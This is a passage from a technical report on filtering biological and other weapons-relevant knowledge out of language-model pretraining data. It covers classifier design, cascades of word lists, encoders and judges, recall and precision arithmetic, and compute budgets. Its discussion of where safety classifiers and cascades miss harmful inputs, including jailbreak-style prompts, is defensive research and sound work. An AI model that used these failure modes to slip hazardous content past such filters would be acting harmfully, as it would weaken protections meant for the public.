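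### From Constitutional Classifiers to a document filter

Anthropic has applied a method from chat safety to weapons knowledge in pretraining data. Chen and colleagues call their small filter a fine-tuned constitutional classifier, and refer readers to an earlier Anthropic paper for details. In that paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained classifiers to block weapons-related requests and replies:

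1. They wrote a constitution with restricted and permitted categories. In their chemical weapons example, buying restricted chemicals is restricted and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A helpful-only model wrote requests in these categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each.
3. A prompted model removed any accidental refusals from this data.
4. The team translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied the examples.
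5. They fine-tuned language models on the result, together with a large pool of harmless text.

Two of these steps are also useful for documents. Permitted categories produce hard negatives, such as ordinary chemistry, and removing refusals keeps the classifier from relying on them to recognise safe text.

The classifier for replies gives a score after every token, so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. If *y* is the label of the complete reply and *p*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens, the training loss is

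loss = *λ* × L(next token) + Σₜ cross-entropy(*y*, *p*ₜ).

The sum trains the classifier to predict, from each partial reply, whether the complete reply is harmful. The first term, weighted by *λ*, is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which the team added to regularise training. During training, they gradually replaced *p*ₜ with the highest score so far, because the system stops a reply as soon as any score crosses the threshold. A document filter can wait until the end of the text. If it used the highest score, a long harmless document would have more chances to cross the threshold by mistake.

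Chen and colleagues only partly describe what they kept from this design. They don't say whether they trained the filter on synthetic replies, web documents or both, or whether it scores every token. Their filter is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller of the two models that Sharma and colleagues used. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, so using a smaller model probably reduced accuracy to some extent. The filter still worked on real pretraining data, but its F1 score comes from synthetic exam answers, which look more like chat replies than like web pages.

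Newer chat classifiers may be harder to reuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) uses "exchange classifiers", which judge a reply together with the request that led to it, but a web page has no such request.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has confirmed that it uses moderation tools on training data but has published few details. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that the company screened training data with its "Moderation API and safety classifiers", removing material that might lead to harmful output or spread dangerous information. Its examples are child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. The Moderation API gives other developers access to some of OpenAI's moderation classifiers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI uses such classifiers for monitoring and enforcement, and that GPT-4 helped label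 the classifiers' training data.

So OpenAI applied at least some classifiers built for moderation to its training data, but it doesn't specify which tool filtered CBRN content. That tool could have been an existing chat classifier, an adapted one, or a new one built for documents. In its description of the filtering, OpenAI gives no threshold, error rate or amount of text removed. It cautions that filtering alone can't address nuanced harms that depend on context, and presents filtering as one of several layers of protection.

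A year later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirmed that the company had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the training data for two models with public weights. The data contained trillions of tokens, and the filtering focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI doesn't mention changing the filters or retesting them on the new data.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on general benchmarks, and gpt-oss was not noticeably worse at biology. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. But the comparison mainly tests the cut to biology data, and it can't show whether the CBRN filters worked because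 the paper doesn't report whether o4-mini's data had also passed through them.

This lack of detail is common. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) says that most proprietary companies don't publish their criteria or methods for filtering data.

### Classifiers that take the policy as input

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models trained to apply any written policy a developer supplies. Llama Guard can also be given new categories, but gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for this and reasons about the policy before it answers. A developer could write a policy that covers only CBRN knowledge and refers to documents instead of requests. This would avoid the bundled categories, and the policy could also specify how to treat news and history.

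The smaller version, with 20 billion parameters, performed best on long texts in *LongGuard*, losing only 15 percentage points of recall between the shortest and longest texts. However, it wrongly flagged about 20% of safe texts at every length. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, only about 0.4% of the documents it flagged would be hazardous, based on its error rates at 4,096 words (own arithmetic). This figure would probably be higher for ordinary web pages, because the safe texts came from safety benchmarks, some of which include harmless text chosen to resemble harmful text. Reasoning before the answer may also make a strict threshold less effective, as Chegini and colleagues found with other models. The model's size makes it better suited to labelling a sample than a whole corpus.

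Neither *LongGuard* nor Mendu and colleagues' study tested guard models on weapons-relevant documents, and there may be no public test of Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on such documents. A developer who wants to reuse a guard model should first test it on expert-labelled documents from the corpus, including long papers and harmless texts on the same subjects.

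## How cascades combine cheap and costly filters

In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute selects the documents to pass to one that uses more. This is one of several ways to combine two filters, and the choice of method has a large effect on recall and precision.

### Three ways to join two filters

A developer can flag a document if either filter flags it, or only if both do. The developer can also run the second filter only on the documents that the first one selects, and use the second filter's result to decide whether to flag them.

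Suppose a word list has 98% recall and an 8% false-positive rate, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows their results on a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Precision | Documents the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 980 | 79,920 | 1.2% | 0 |
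| Classifier alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 1,000,000 |
| Flag if either fires | 999 | 89,111 | 1.1% | 919,100 |
| Flag if both fire | 931 | 799 | 54% | 1,000,000 |
| Escalate, then decide | 931 | 799 | 54% | 80,900 |

(All values own arithmetic.)

Flagging a document when either filter flags it misses only the 2% × 5% = 0.1% of hazardous documents that both filters miss, but it includes the false alarms of both. Requiring both filters to flag it removes most of the false alarms and lowers recall to 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%. Escalation flags the same documents as requiring both, but runs the classifier on only 8% of the documents.

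Recall drops to 93% because hazardous documents that the word list misses never reach the classifier, so no later stage can recover them. Even a perfect classifier would leave recall at 98%, and every further stage that can clear documents may lower it. Three stages that each catch 95% of the hazardous documents they receive would together catch 86%. To reach 95% overall behind a list with 98% recall, a developer needs a classifier that catches 96.9% of the hazardous documents it receives (own arithmetic).

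The first stage therefore needs very high recall, while its precision only has to be good enough to keep the next stage's workload manageable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a word list designed this way, though it targets text about AI systems in conflict with humans rather than text about weapons. The researchers labelled 529 documents by hand and added terms, aiming to catch all 230 that depicted such conflicts while flagging less than 10% of the training data. A list that caught all 230 could still miss about 1.3% of such documents (own arithmetic, at 95% confidence), and possibly more, because the researchers evaluated the list on the same documents they used to design it.

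### When filters make the same mistakes

Real filters rarely make independent errors. A popular account with little technical vocabulary contains few listed terms, and it also looks unlike the scientific papers from which a hazard classifier may have learned. Both filters are then likely to miss it. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two recalls over all hazardous documents, the recall of the cascade is

recall = *r*₁*r*₂ + *c*,

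where *c* is the covariance of the two filters' verdicts on hazardous documents. It is positive when they tend to miss the same ones. In the example, *c* can raise recall from 93.1% to at most 95%, which happens when the classifier also misses everything the word list misses. Shared errors have the opposite effect on a filter that flags on either signal. Its recall falls from 99.9% towards 98%, because the second filter has less to add.

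Shared false alarms matter more. If the word list also flags every harmless document that the classifier wrongly flags, the cascade keeps all 9,990 of the classifier's false alarms. The word list still saves computing, but precision falls from 54% to 8.5%, slightly below the 8.7% of the classifier alone (own arithmetic). This is a realistic worry because a harmless virology paper can trigger both filters.

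There is little direct evidence on how much different filters' errors overlap. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier based on word frequencies with Mamba-130M, a small neural network, on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They found that 23% of the two models' errors overlapped and concluded that the models fail on largely separate inputs. But each model was wrong on about 4% of prompts, so if their errors were independent, only 2% to 4% would have overlapped, depending on how overlap is counted (own arithmetic). The errors were therefore far from independent, even though most were not shared.

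Filters that work in different ways seem to complement each other better. Cunningham and colleagues combined two chat classifiers of different sizes, and separately combined a classifier with a probe, a small model that takes another model's internal activations as input. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier improved performance more. All three had the same training distribution, so the difference probably came from their inputs.

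### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

The best-documented cascade for hazardous pretraining data is the one that O'Brien and colleagues built from a word list and a fine-tuned encoder.

To build the word list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B go through the 15,231 forget papers in the training set and extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. The prompt excluded general words that the Covid pandemic had made common. In a second round, the same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team also removed terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, using validation data to choose the cutoff. Forget papers account for at least 40% of the occurrences of each of the 6,178 terms in the final list.

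The pipeline then handles each document as follows:

1. A program counts how many listed terms the document contains. This is a simple text search that runs on ordinary processors.
2. If there are fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus and no model reads it. (One sentence in the paper implies that a document needs more than two terms for escalation, but the other descriptions say two or more.)
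3. Otherwise, the document goes to the encoder, which scores it for proxy knowledge. The encoder reads long documents in chunks and uses the highest score.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the document leaves the corpus.

In the paper's illustration, a sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus passes at step 2, while advice about covering one's mouth when coughing goes on to the encoder, which clears it.

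The pretraining corpus had 409.9 million documents. The word list cleared 91.58% of them, or about 375 million, which left 34.5 million for the encoder to classify (own arithmetic), so the whole filtering process used less than 1% as much computing as training the language model.

On test papers and their rewrites, the list had 98.0% recall, 58% precision and an F1 score of 0.73. With the judge-labelled web documents added, recall was 98.2%, precision 44% and F1 0.61. The team had drawn those web documents only from ones the list flagged, so all 1,027 hazardous documents counted as true positives and all 6,637 harmless ones as false positives. Recall on the web as a whole is therefore probably lower than 98.2%.

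Neither precision figure applies to the real corpus. In the first test, 43% of the documents were positive, and the list flagged about 53% of the harmless ones (this report's calculation) because much of the harmless text was scientific. If the list were used on the web without a second stage, nearly nine out of ten documents it removed would be harmless, based on the judge's labels.

### How much each version removed

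O'Brien and colleagues prepared several versions of the data. For one, they used only the word list and removed everything it flagged. For others, they added the encoder with a threshold of 0.0105 or 0.5.

| Data | Filter | Share removed | Documents removed (own arithmetic) | Share of list-flagged documents cleared by the encoder (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | List alone | 8.42% | 34.5 million | None |
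| Pretraining | List, then encoder at 0.5 | 0.94% | 3.9 million | 89% |
| Annealing | List alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million | None |
| Annealing | List, then encoder at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million | 47% |
| Annealing | List, then encoder at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million | 78% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the encoder removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which is probably about what the judge would have removed. The judge labelled 11.4% of its sample of flagged web documents positive, and applying that rate to the 8.42% of documents that were flagged gives 0.96% (own arithmetic). If that sample was random, the encoder had learned the judge's positive rate, but this doesn't show that the two would have removed the same documents.

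The encoder cleared a smaller share of the annealing documents at the same threshold, probably because about 35% of them were academic papers (own arithmetic). Most of the documents the cascade removed from the annealing data were academic papers or web pages. The cascade mostly agreed with the list alone on those two sources. They disagreed far more on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, where the list had flagged many documents that the encoder cleared.

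Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 made the filter remove about two and a half times as many annealing documents. Judging whether this was worthwhile requires evaluating the models trained on the data.

### What the trained models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data, covering every combination of the two filters in the two phases. They kept the encoder's threshold at 0.0105 throughout this comparison.

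The researchers measured proxy knowledge in two ways, because models can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without knowledge of the subject. The "robust" version of WMDP's biology test removes 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. In the cloze version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together, and count the most probable answer as its choice. Chance is 25% on both. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and text prediction.

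| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP robust | WMDP cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| List | List and encoder | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List and encoder | List and encoder | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| List and encoder | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

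All four filters reduced proxy knowledge. The robust score fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, which is 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance (own calculation). The cloze score fell almost to chance.

The differences between the four filters are much less certain. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points (own arithmetic), and the four filtered models are within 2.8 points of one another. The unfiltered model's robust score is 42.97% here but 43.20% and 43.55% in other parts of the paper. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs add to the uncertainty.

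Adding the encoder in annealing kept almost half of the documents that the list alone would have removed, and it seems to have helped. MMLU rose by 1.6 points when the team had filtered the pretraining data with the list alone, and by 0.8 points when they had used both stages in pretraining. In both cases, robust WMDP scores fell slightly and cloze scores rose slightly, so there is no clear sign that the encoder restored much proxy knowledge.

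The case for using the encoder in pretraining is weaker. MMLU stayed the same in one comparison and fell by 0.9 points in the other, while robust WMDP scores rose by more than a point in both. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that an encoder in pretraining generally reduces the damage to general knowledge, but their MMLU results don't show this. One possible explanation is that a 500-billion-token web corpus contains so much ordinary biology that losing 8% of the documents does little harm, whereas the much smaller annealing set contains less, so filtering it could do more harm.

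The general average needs particular caution. The model with the highest average, 57.88%, appears to have gained 1.8 points from filtering, but nearly all of that comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (own arithmetic). The paper reports the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.08% in this comparison and 51.87% elsewhere, and that difference could account for most of the apparent gain.

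In its blog post, the team says its most effective setup was to filter with the list in pretraining and with both stages in annealing. The results support this choice, though not by a wide margin. The comparison leaves out the model trained with a threshold of 0.5 in both phases, which would show whether removing only 0.94% of the pretraining documents is enough. If that model showed as little knowledge of proxy biology as the others, developers could keep millions of ordinary documents without making their models less safe.

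The recall a filter needs might also depend on the size of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. Recall that is sufficient for a 6.9-billion-parameter model may leave enough hazardous text for a much larger model to learn from.

### Replacing what the filter removes

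A filter for biological hazards removes mostly biomedical text, so science makes up a smaller share of the remaining data. Training on less biology may make a model worse at the subject, even if none of the removed documents contained anything unique. The developer can add general web pages to restore the number of tokens, but this doesn't restore the balance of subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues instead replaced the removed annealing documents with documents that the word list had flagged but the encoder had classified as harmless. These documents use enough of the listed vocabulary to be close to the target field. The aim was to keep about as much scientific text in the data as before. This kind of replacement needs a second stage, because a word list used alone removes every document it flags and leaves none to use as replacements.

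The drawback of this method is that it repeats documents, including any hazardous ones the encoder wrongly cleared. The encoder cleared 4.40% of the annealing documents after the list had flagged them, and the team had to replace 4.96%. If the replacements all came from the cleared documents, each of these would appear a little more than twice on average (own arithmetic). Repeating a hazardous document makes a model more likely to learn its contents. Drawing replacements from fresh documents that pass the same two stages would avoid the repetition, and choosing only those with the lowest encoder scores would reduce the risk further.

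The model with the encoder in annealing did better on MMLU, but it was trained both on harmless documents that the list alone would have removed and on extra scientific text that replaced the documents filtered out. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of replacement. Training another model with the encoder, but with ordinary web pages as replacements, would show how much each contributed.

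### When an early stage is confidently wrong

In the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, the word list can keep a document but can't remove one by itself. Majhi and colleagues tested a cascade in which any stage can make the final decision to accept or reject an input. They used chat prompts instead of documents, but their data on how the cascade fails are unusually clear.

Their pipeline, GuardChain, starts with a set of fixed text patterns. Next comes LightGBM, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and combines many small decision trees based on word frequencies. The last stage is Mamba-130M, which runs on a graphics processor. For a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a margin *δ* of 0.15, a stage's rule is:

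- block the prompt if *s* > 0.5 + *δ*,
- allow it if *s* < 0.5 − *δ*,
- escalate it otherwise.

Only 1.9% of prompts from the same sources as the training data reached the last stage. The researchers present this as a success because the pipeline avoided most of the heavy computation. But its F1 score was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM alone. Putting text patterns in front of LightGBM lowered the score to 0.909, and the last stage then saw too few prompts to make up the loss. A developer who adds a lightweight first stage should therefore compare the whole cascade with its later stages running alone.

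The problem was much worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on five others, which contained 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Mamba-130M alone had an F1 score of 0.981, and the full pipeline scored 0.573. (Because 97% of the test prompts were harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.985, so these scores mostly reflect recall.)

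The first two stages labelled 2,307 of the harmful prompts (72.2%) as harmless. Majhi and colleagues describe these as errors too confident to trigger escalation, but also report that the last stage recovered 397 of them. The full pipeline therefore missed about 60% of the harmful prompts (own arithmetic). LightGBM had learned which words were common in harmful prompts from the four training collections. When a new prompt contained none of those words, the classifier gave it a low score, where a better-calibrated model would have given a score that reflected uncertainty.

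Raising the margin *δ* from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the F1 score on unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and changed the score on familiar ones by no more than 0.002. A wider margin still can't help with a harmful prompt that scores near zero.

A hazard filter for pretraining data has the same weakness, and a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents is bound to contain text unlike anything in the filter's training set. A word list makes the equivalent of a confident error when a hazardous document contains fewer than two of the listed terms. As a precaution, the developer can also send the last stage a small random sample of the documents that the first stage cleared. The sample would catch few hazardous documents, but it would show which kinds the first stage misses.

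### A judge as the last stage

O'Brien and colleagues point out that adding stages after the encoder could improve precision, although they used no large language model in their main filtering run. A language-model judge could be particularly useful for catching the false alarms that remained, such as economic news that mentions the pandemic.

Chen and colleagues' unsuccessful second stage appears to be the only published test of a judge in this position in a pretraining filter. Some cascades for chats have been described in more detail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that starts with a probe and ends with a prompted language model, which reads only the cases that the probe scores between two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. Widening this range sends more cases to the language model and uses more computation. Cunningham and colleagues also put a probe first,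 and report that the larger classifier behind it accounts for nearly all of the cascade's computation.

Two thresholds would also limit the harm a poor judge can do in a hazard filter. Suppose a classifier gives 700 of 1,000 hazardous documents a very high score, 250 a middling one and 50 a low one, and that the judge recognises only 60% of the hazardous documents it reads. If the judge reviews everything with a high or middling score, it clears 380 hazardous documents, and recall is 57%. If the filter removes the 700 high-scoring documents without sending them to the judge, recall is 85% (own arithmetic). However, the filter then also removes harmless documents with very high scores, which the judge might have cleared.

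A filter could use the two thresholds from *Deep Ignorance*, removing the 2.02% of annealing documents that score above 0.5 and sending the 2.94% that score between 0.0105 and 0.5 to a judge. The judge would read about 2.6 million of the 89 million documents (own arithmetic).

Llama 3.3 70B labelled the encoder's web documents. If it also reviewed the encoder's decisions with the same prompt, it could correct cases where the encoder had failed to match its labelling, but it would repeat its own systematic errors. A different model, or a prompt about usable detail instead of subject matter, would be more likely to catch those errors.

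## What it costs to classify trillions of tokens

Screening documents with a word list before running a classifier saves computing, but any hazardous document the list misses stays in the corpus. Whether the savings justify the misses depends on how much computing the classifier would need without the list, which a developer can estimate before running anything.

### The budget in FLOP

Developers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. When a neural network reads a token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. A classifier with *q* parameters therefore needs about 2*q* FLOP per token, and for *D* tokens

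filtering = 2*qD*.

Training takes about three times as much work per parameter, because the training algorithm also has to go back through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. For a language model with *P* parameters,

training = 6*PD*.

If the classifier processes exactly the text that the language model trains on, *D* cancels out and filtering takes *q*/(3*P*) as much compute as the training run. This fraction does not depend on the size of the corpus, and it shrinks as the language model grows.

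Two corrections make the estimate more realistic. Only a share *s* of the tokens may reach the classifier, and the pool of candidate text may be *k* times as large as the training set:

filtering / training = *s* × *k* × *q* / (3*P*).

The pool is often larger than the training mix because developers collect more text than they use, as Chen and colleagues did. The main sources in the Olmo 3 pool held about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the training mix held 5.93 trillion, so *k* would be about 1.6 (my calculation).

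The table applies the formulas to 15 trillion tokens, with *s* and *k* both equal to 1.

| Scorer | FLOP to read 15 trillion tokens | Share of training a 7-billion-parameter model | A 70-billion-parameter model | A 400-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 0.4 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 38% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Judge, 70 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 333% | 33% | 5.8% |

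(All values own arithmetic.)

The encoder takes little enough compute to be practical in every column. The judge would take more than three times as much compute as training the smallest model. If it read only 1% of the tokens, its compute would drop to 0.33% of that needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model (own arithmetic).

The formula underestimates the computation a judge needs, because a judge also processes its policy and generates an answer. In the *Essential-Web v1.0* project, a 32-billion-parameter model generated an average of 791 tokens per page, and the pages averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, so the answers alone increased the number of tokens processed by more than three-quarters (own arithmetic). The formula also leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some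 of their parameters for each token, *q* should count only the parameters in use.

### The Deep Ignorance accounts

O'Brien and colleagues published an itemised budget for the version of their filter that ran both stages, word list and encoder, on the pretraining and annealing data.

| Job | FLOP | Share of the total (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
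| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the encoder | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Filtering the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

The filter added 0.83% to the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train one language model. This fell to 0.61% when the team used only the word list on the pretraining data and both stages on the annealing data. They left out CPU work, such as the word search, because it takes very little compute in comparison.

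The 0.83% figure depends partly on how the team counted training compute. Their runs used 8.32*PD* FLOP instead of the standard 6*PD*, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Measured against 6*PD*, the filter's compute would be about 1.2% of training compute (own arithmetic).

Generating and labelling data took 2.3 times as much compute as running the filter (own arithmetic). The largest item was synthetic documents, made by rewriting scientific papers. The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rewriting, but the budget lists Llama 3.3 70B. At that size, the 1.33 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this item allows about 10,600 tokens per rewrite, which is reasonable for a scientific paper, some examples and the new document. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it would allow over 90,000 (own arithmetic), so the larger model seems more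 likely. Using the smaller one would have cut total compute by almost half.

The budget also shows that the word list saved less compute than the number of flagged documents suggests. The list sent 8.42% of the pretraining documents to the encoder, but 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder to read about 87 billion tokens, or 17% of the pretraining text (own arithmetic). The flagged documents must have been about twice as long as average, probably because a longer text has more chances to contain two listed terms. A developer who estimates *s* from a count of documents can therefore need twice as much compute as planned.

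Without the word list, the encoder would have read all 550 billion tokens, which takes about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The classifier pass would have risen from 0.25% of training compute to 1.4%, and the whole project from 0.83% to about 2% (own arithmetic). The list can miss hazardous documents and saves little compute, so the case for it in FLOP is weak even for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and it gets weaker as models grow.

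The compute used for labeling matters less for a large corpus, because it doesn't grow with the amount of text to classify. Building the *Deep Ignorance* classifier took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.5% of what its encoder would need to read 15 trillion tokens. Having the 70-billion-parameter judge label another million documents of the same average length would add about 5% to the compute for that pass (own arithmetic), so it makes little sense to limit labeling to save compute at that scale.

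### Why the filter took longer than its FLOP suggest

O'Brien and colleagues report that their "end-to-end" filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 GPUs. That comes to 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours they needed to train one language model (own arithmetic). This percentage is about 22 times the filter's 0.83% share of the FLOP.

The paper doesn't list what the run included. Elsewhere it uses "end-to-end" for filtering both the pretraining and the annealing data, so the run probably consisted of those two passes, with the word search. Even if the run also included labelling and rewriting, they would not explain the gap. They involved about 165,000 requests to a large model, and *Essential-Web v1.0* reports 0.62 requests per second on each GPU for a 72-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the requests would take 74 GPU-hours (own arithmetic). Scientific papers are longer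 than web pages and the GPUs were of another type, but even several times 74 GPU-hours would be a small part of the 2,880.

If the run was only the two filtering passes, each GPU averaged about 7.4 trillion FLOP per second. During language model training, the same type of GPU averaged 558 trillion, about 75 times as many (own arithmetic). A GPU reaches high speeds only when it has large, regular blocks of arithmetic to do, and several things could have prevented that here:

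- **Padding.** A GPU processes texts in batches, and simple software fills every text up to the length of the longest. Take a batch with one passage of 8,000 tokens and 31 of 500. It contains 23,500 real tokens but takes up 256,000 positions, so 91% of the work goes into padding (own arithmetic).
- **Data loading.** Ordinary processors have to read, decompress and tokenize the text. A small encoder gets through a batch so quickly that it may spend most of its time waiting for the next one.
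- **The word search.** If the search ran on the same machines before the encoder started, the GPUs were idle but still counted towards the 1.5 days. Searching for 6,178 terms one after another is slow, though there are algorithms that look for all of them in a single pass.
- **Precision.** The team trained the encoder with 32-bit numbers. If they also ran it that way, the GPUs worked several times more slowly than they could have with 16-bit numbers.

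The paper gives no breakdown, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. A team that planned to filter once, for a research project, also had little reason to optimise. The same inefficiency would be serious for a larger corpus. Reading 15 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would take about 6,000 GPU-hours at the training speed and about 450,000 at the filtering speed (own arithmetic).

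The 18% is also relative to a single training run, but a developer can filter the data once and train many models on the result. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would take roughly ten times as many GPU-hours, so the same filtering run would be about 1.8% of the training compute (own arithmetic).

### What other projects measured

Projects that labelled web text for quality or subject have shown how fast classifiers can run in practice.

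*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that scoring 15 trillion tokens for educational value took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. *Essential-Web v1.0* used a 0.5-billion-parameter generative model to label 24 trillion tokens in about 90,000 MI300X GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 GPUs. *propella-1* (2026), which introduces a 4-billion-parameter model for labelling documents, reports labelling about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 A100s, an older GPU. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical web text, used the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge to label one million documents in 78 H100 GPU-hours.

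| Project | Scorer | Text labelled | GPU-hours | Documents per second per GPU (own arithmetic) | Tokens per second per GPU (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Frozen encoder, linear layer | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 | Not reported | 694,000 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Generative, 0.5 billion parameters | 23.6 billion documents | 90,000 | 73 | 74,000 |
| *propella-1* | Generative, 4 billion | 500 million documents | 13,800 (own arithmetic) | 10 | Not reported |
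| *Where Does the Signal Live?* | Judge, 30 billion, about 3 billion in use | 1 million documents | 78 | 3.6 | Not reported |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Encoder, 0.4 billion, behind a word list | 43 million flagged documents | 2,880 | 4.1 | About 9,000 |

The GPUs and document lengths differ, so only large differences in speed mean much. The *Deep Ignorance* encoder processed flagged documents at about the same rate as a 30-billion-parameter judge reading medical pages. The flagged documents were probably longer, but the similar rates are further evidence that something other than the encoder's computation slowed the run.

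There seems to be no published figure for the GPU time used to label any 2026 corpus with more than ten trillion labelled tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes labelling 7.751 billion web documents (6.754 trillion tokens), with three quality scores each.

In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the 32-billion-parameter teacher processed 1.4 documents per second on each GPU. At that speed, judging the whole corpus of 23.6 billion documents would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the team's 512 GPUs (own arithmetic).

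FLOP counts can be a poor guide to speed when a model writes out its answers. The student has 64 times fewer parameters than the teacher, but it was only 3.6 times as fast until the team shortened the student's answers. The GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token the model writes, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In another test, the team replaced the written answer with a classification layer, and speed rose from 70 documents per second to 189. A hazard classifier only has to output one number per document, so it doesn't need to generate text during the full pass.

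### Engineering savings

Removing duplicates before scoring is probably the simplest way to save compute. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, it would leave only about a quarter of the documents to score (own arithmetic). The FineWeb team scored its text after deduplication but had removed duplicates only within each web snapshot, so a page that appeared in several snapshots could still be scored several times. A developer who wants to keep such copies can compute a short fingerprint of each text, score one copy and give the others the same score.

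Sorting passages by length reduces padding because each batch then contains passages of similar length. In the example above, the 31 short passages would no longer be padded to match the long one. Some software avoids padding altogether by joining texts end to end and tracking where each one begins.

Lower precision means storing the classifier's parameters and intermediate results with fewer bits. This makes the arithmetic faster and changes the scores slightly. The change may not matter at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.0105 it could move many documents across the threshold. Scoring a few thousand documents at both precisions would show how many decisions change.

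Classifiers can also share an embedding. The encoder uses nearly all the compute, so a developer who wants separate scores for biological, chemical and nuclear hazards can run it once and feed the embedding to three small classifiers. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) did something similar for document quality at Amazon in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They stored an embedding for each document and trained a 73-million-parameter network to predict 14 kinds of label from it. This network ran 50 times as fast as a 0.5-billion-parameter generative model, though the figure probably leaves out the time spent computing the embeddings. The team could then score new filters in hours instead of days.

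The saving lowers accuracy. The shared embedding covered only 512 tokens, and exact agreement with the generative model's labels fell by 7.5% overall. It fell by only 2.1% for timeliness, which is usually clear from a page's opening paragraphs, but by 17.4% for one of the document-type labels, which depends on the whole text. Hazard is more like document type, because the usable detail may come late in a paper.

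*Luxical* (2025) describes a tool that computes embeddings on CPUs instead of GPUs, using word frequencies and a small neural network. Its embeddings are nearly as good as those of larger encoders for coarse distinctions. They could be good enough to find biology papers, but probably not to tell a hazardous protocol from a review article.

Some teams replace the classifier with a faster one. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes scoring three million documents with ten fastText classifiers, including a version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier reported to be about as accurate as the original. Educational quality may be easier to recognise from vocabulary than hazard is, so a developer would have to test a replacement on hard negatives before using it to find hazardous documents.

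### What a stored score can and cannot save

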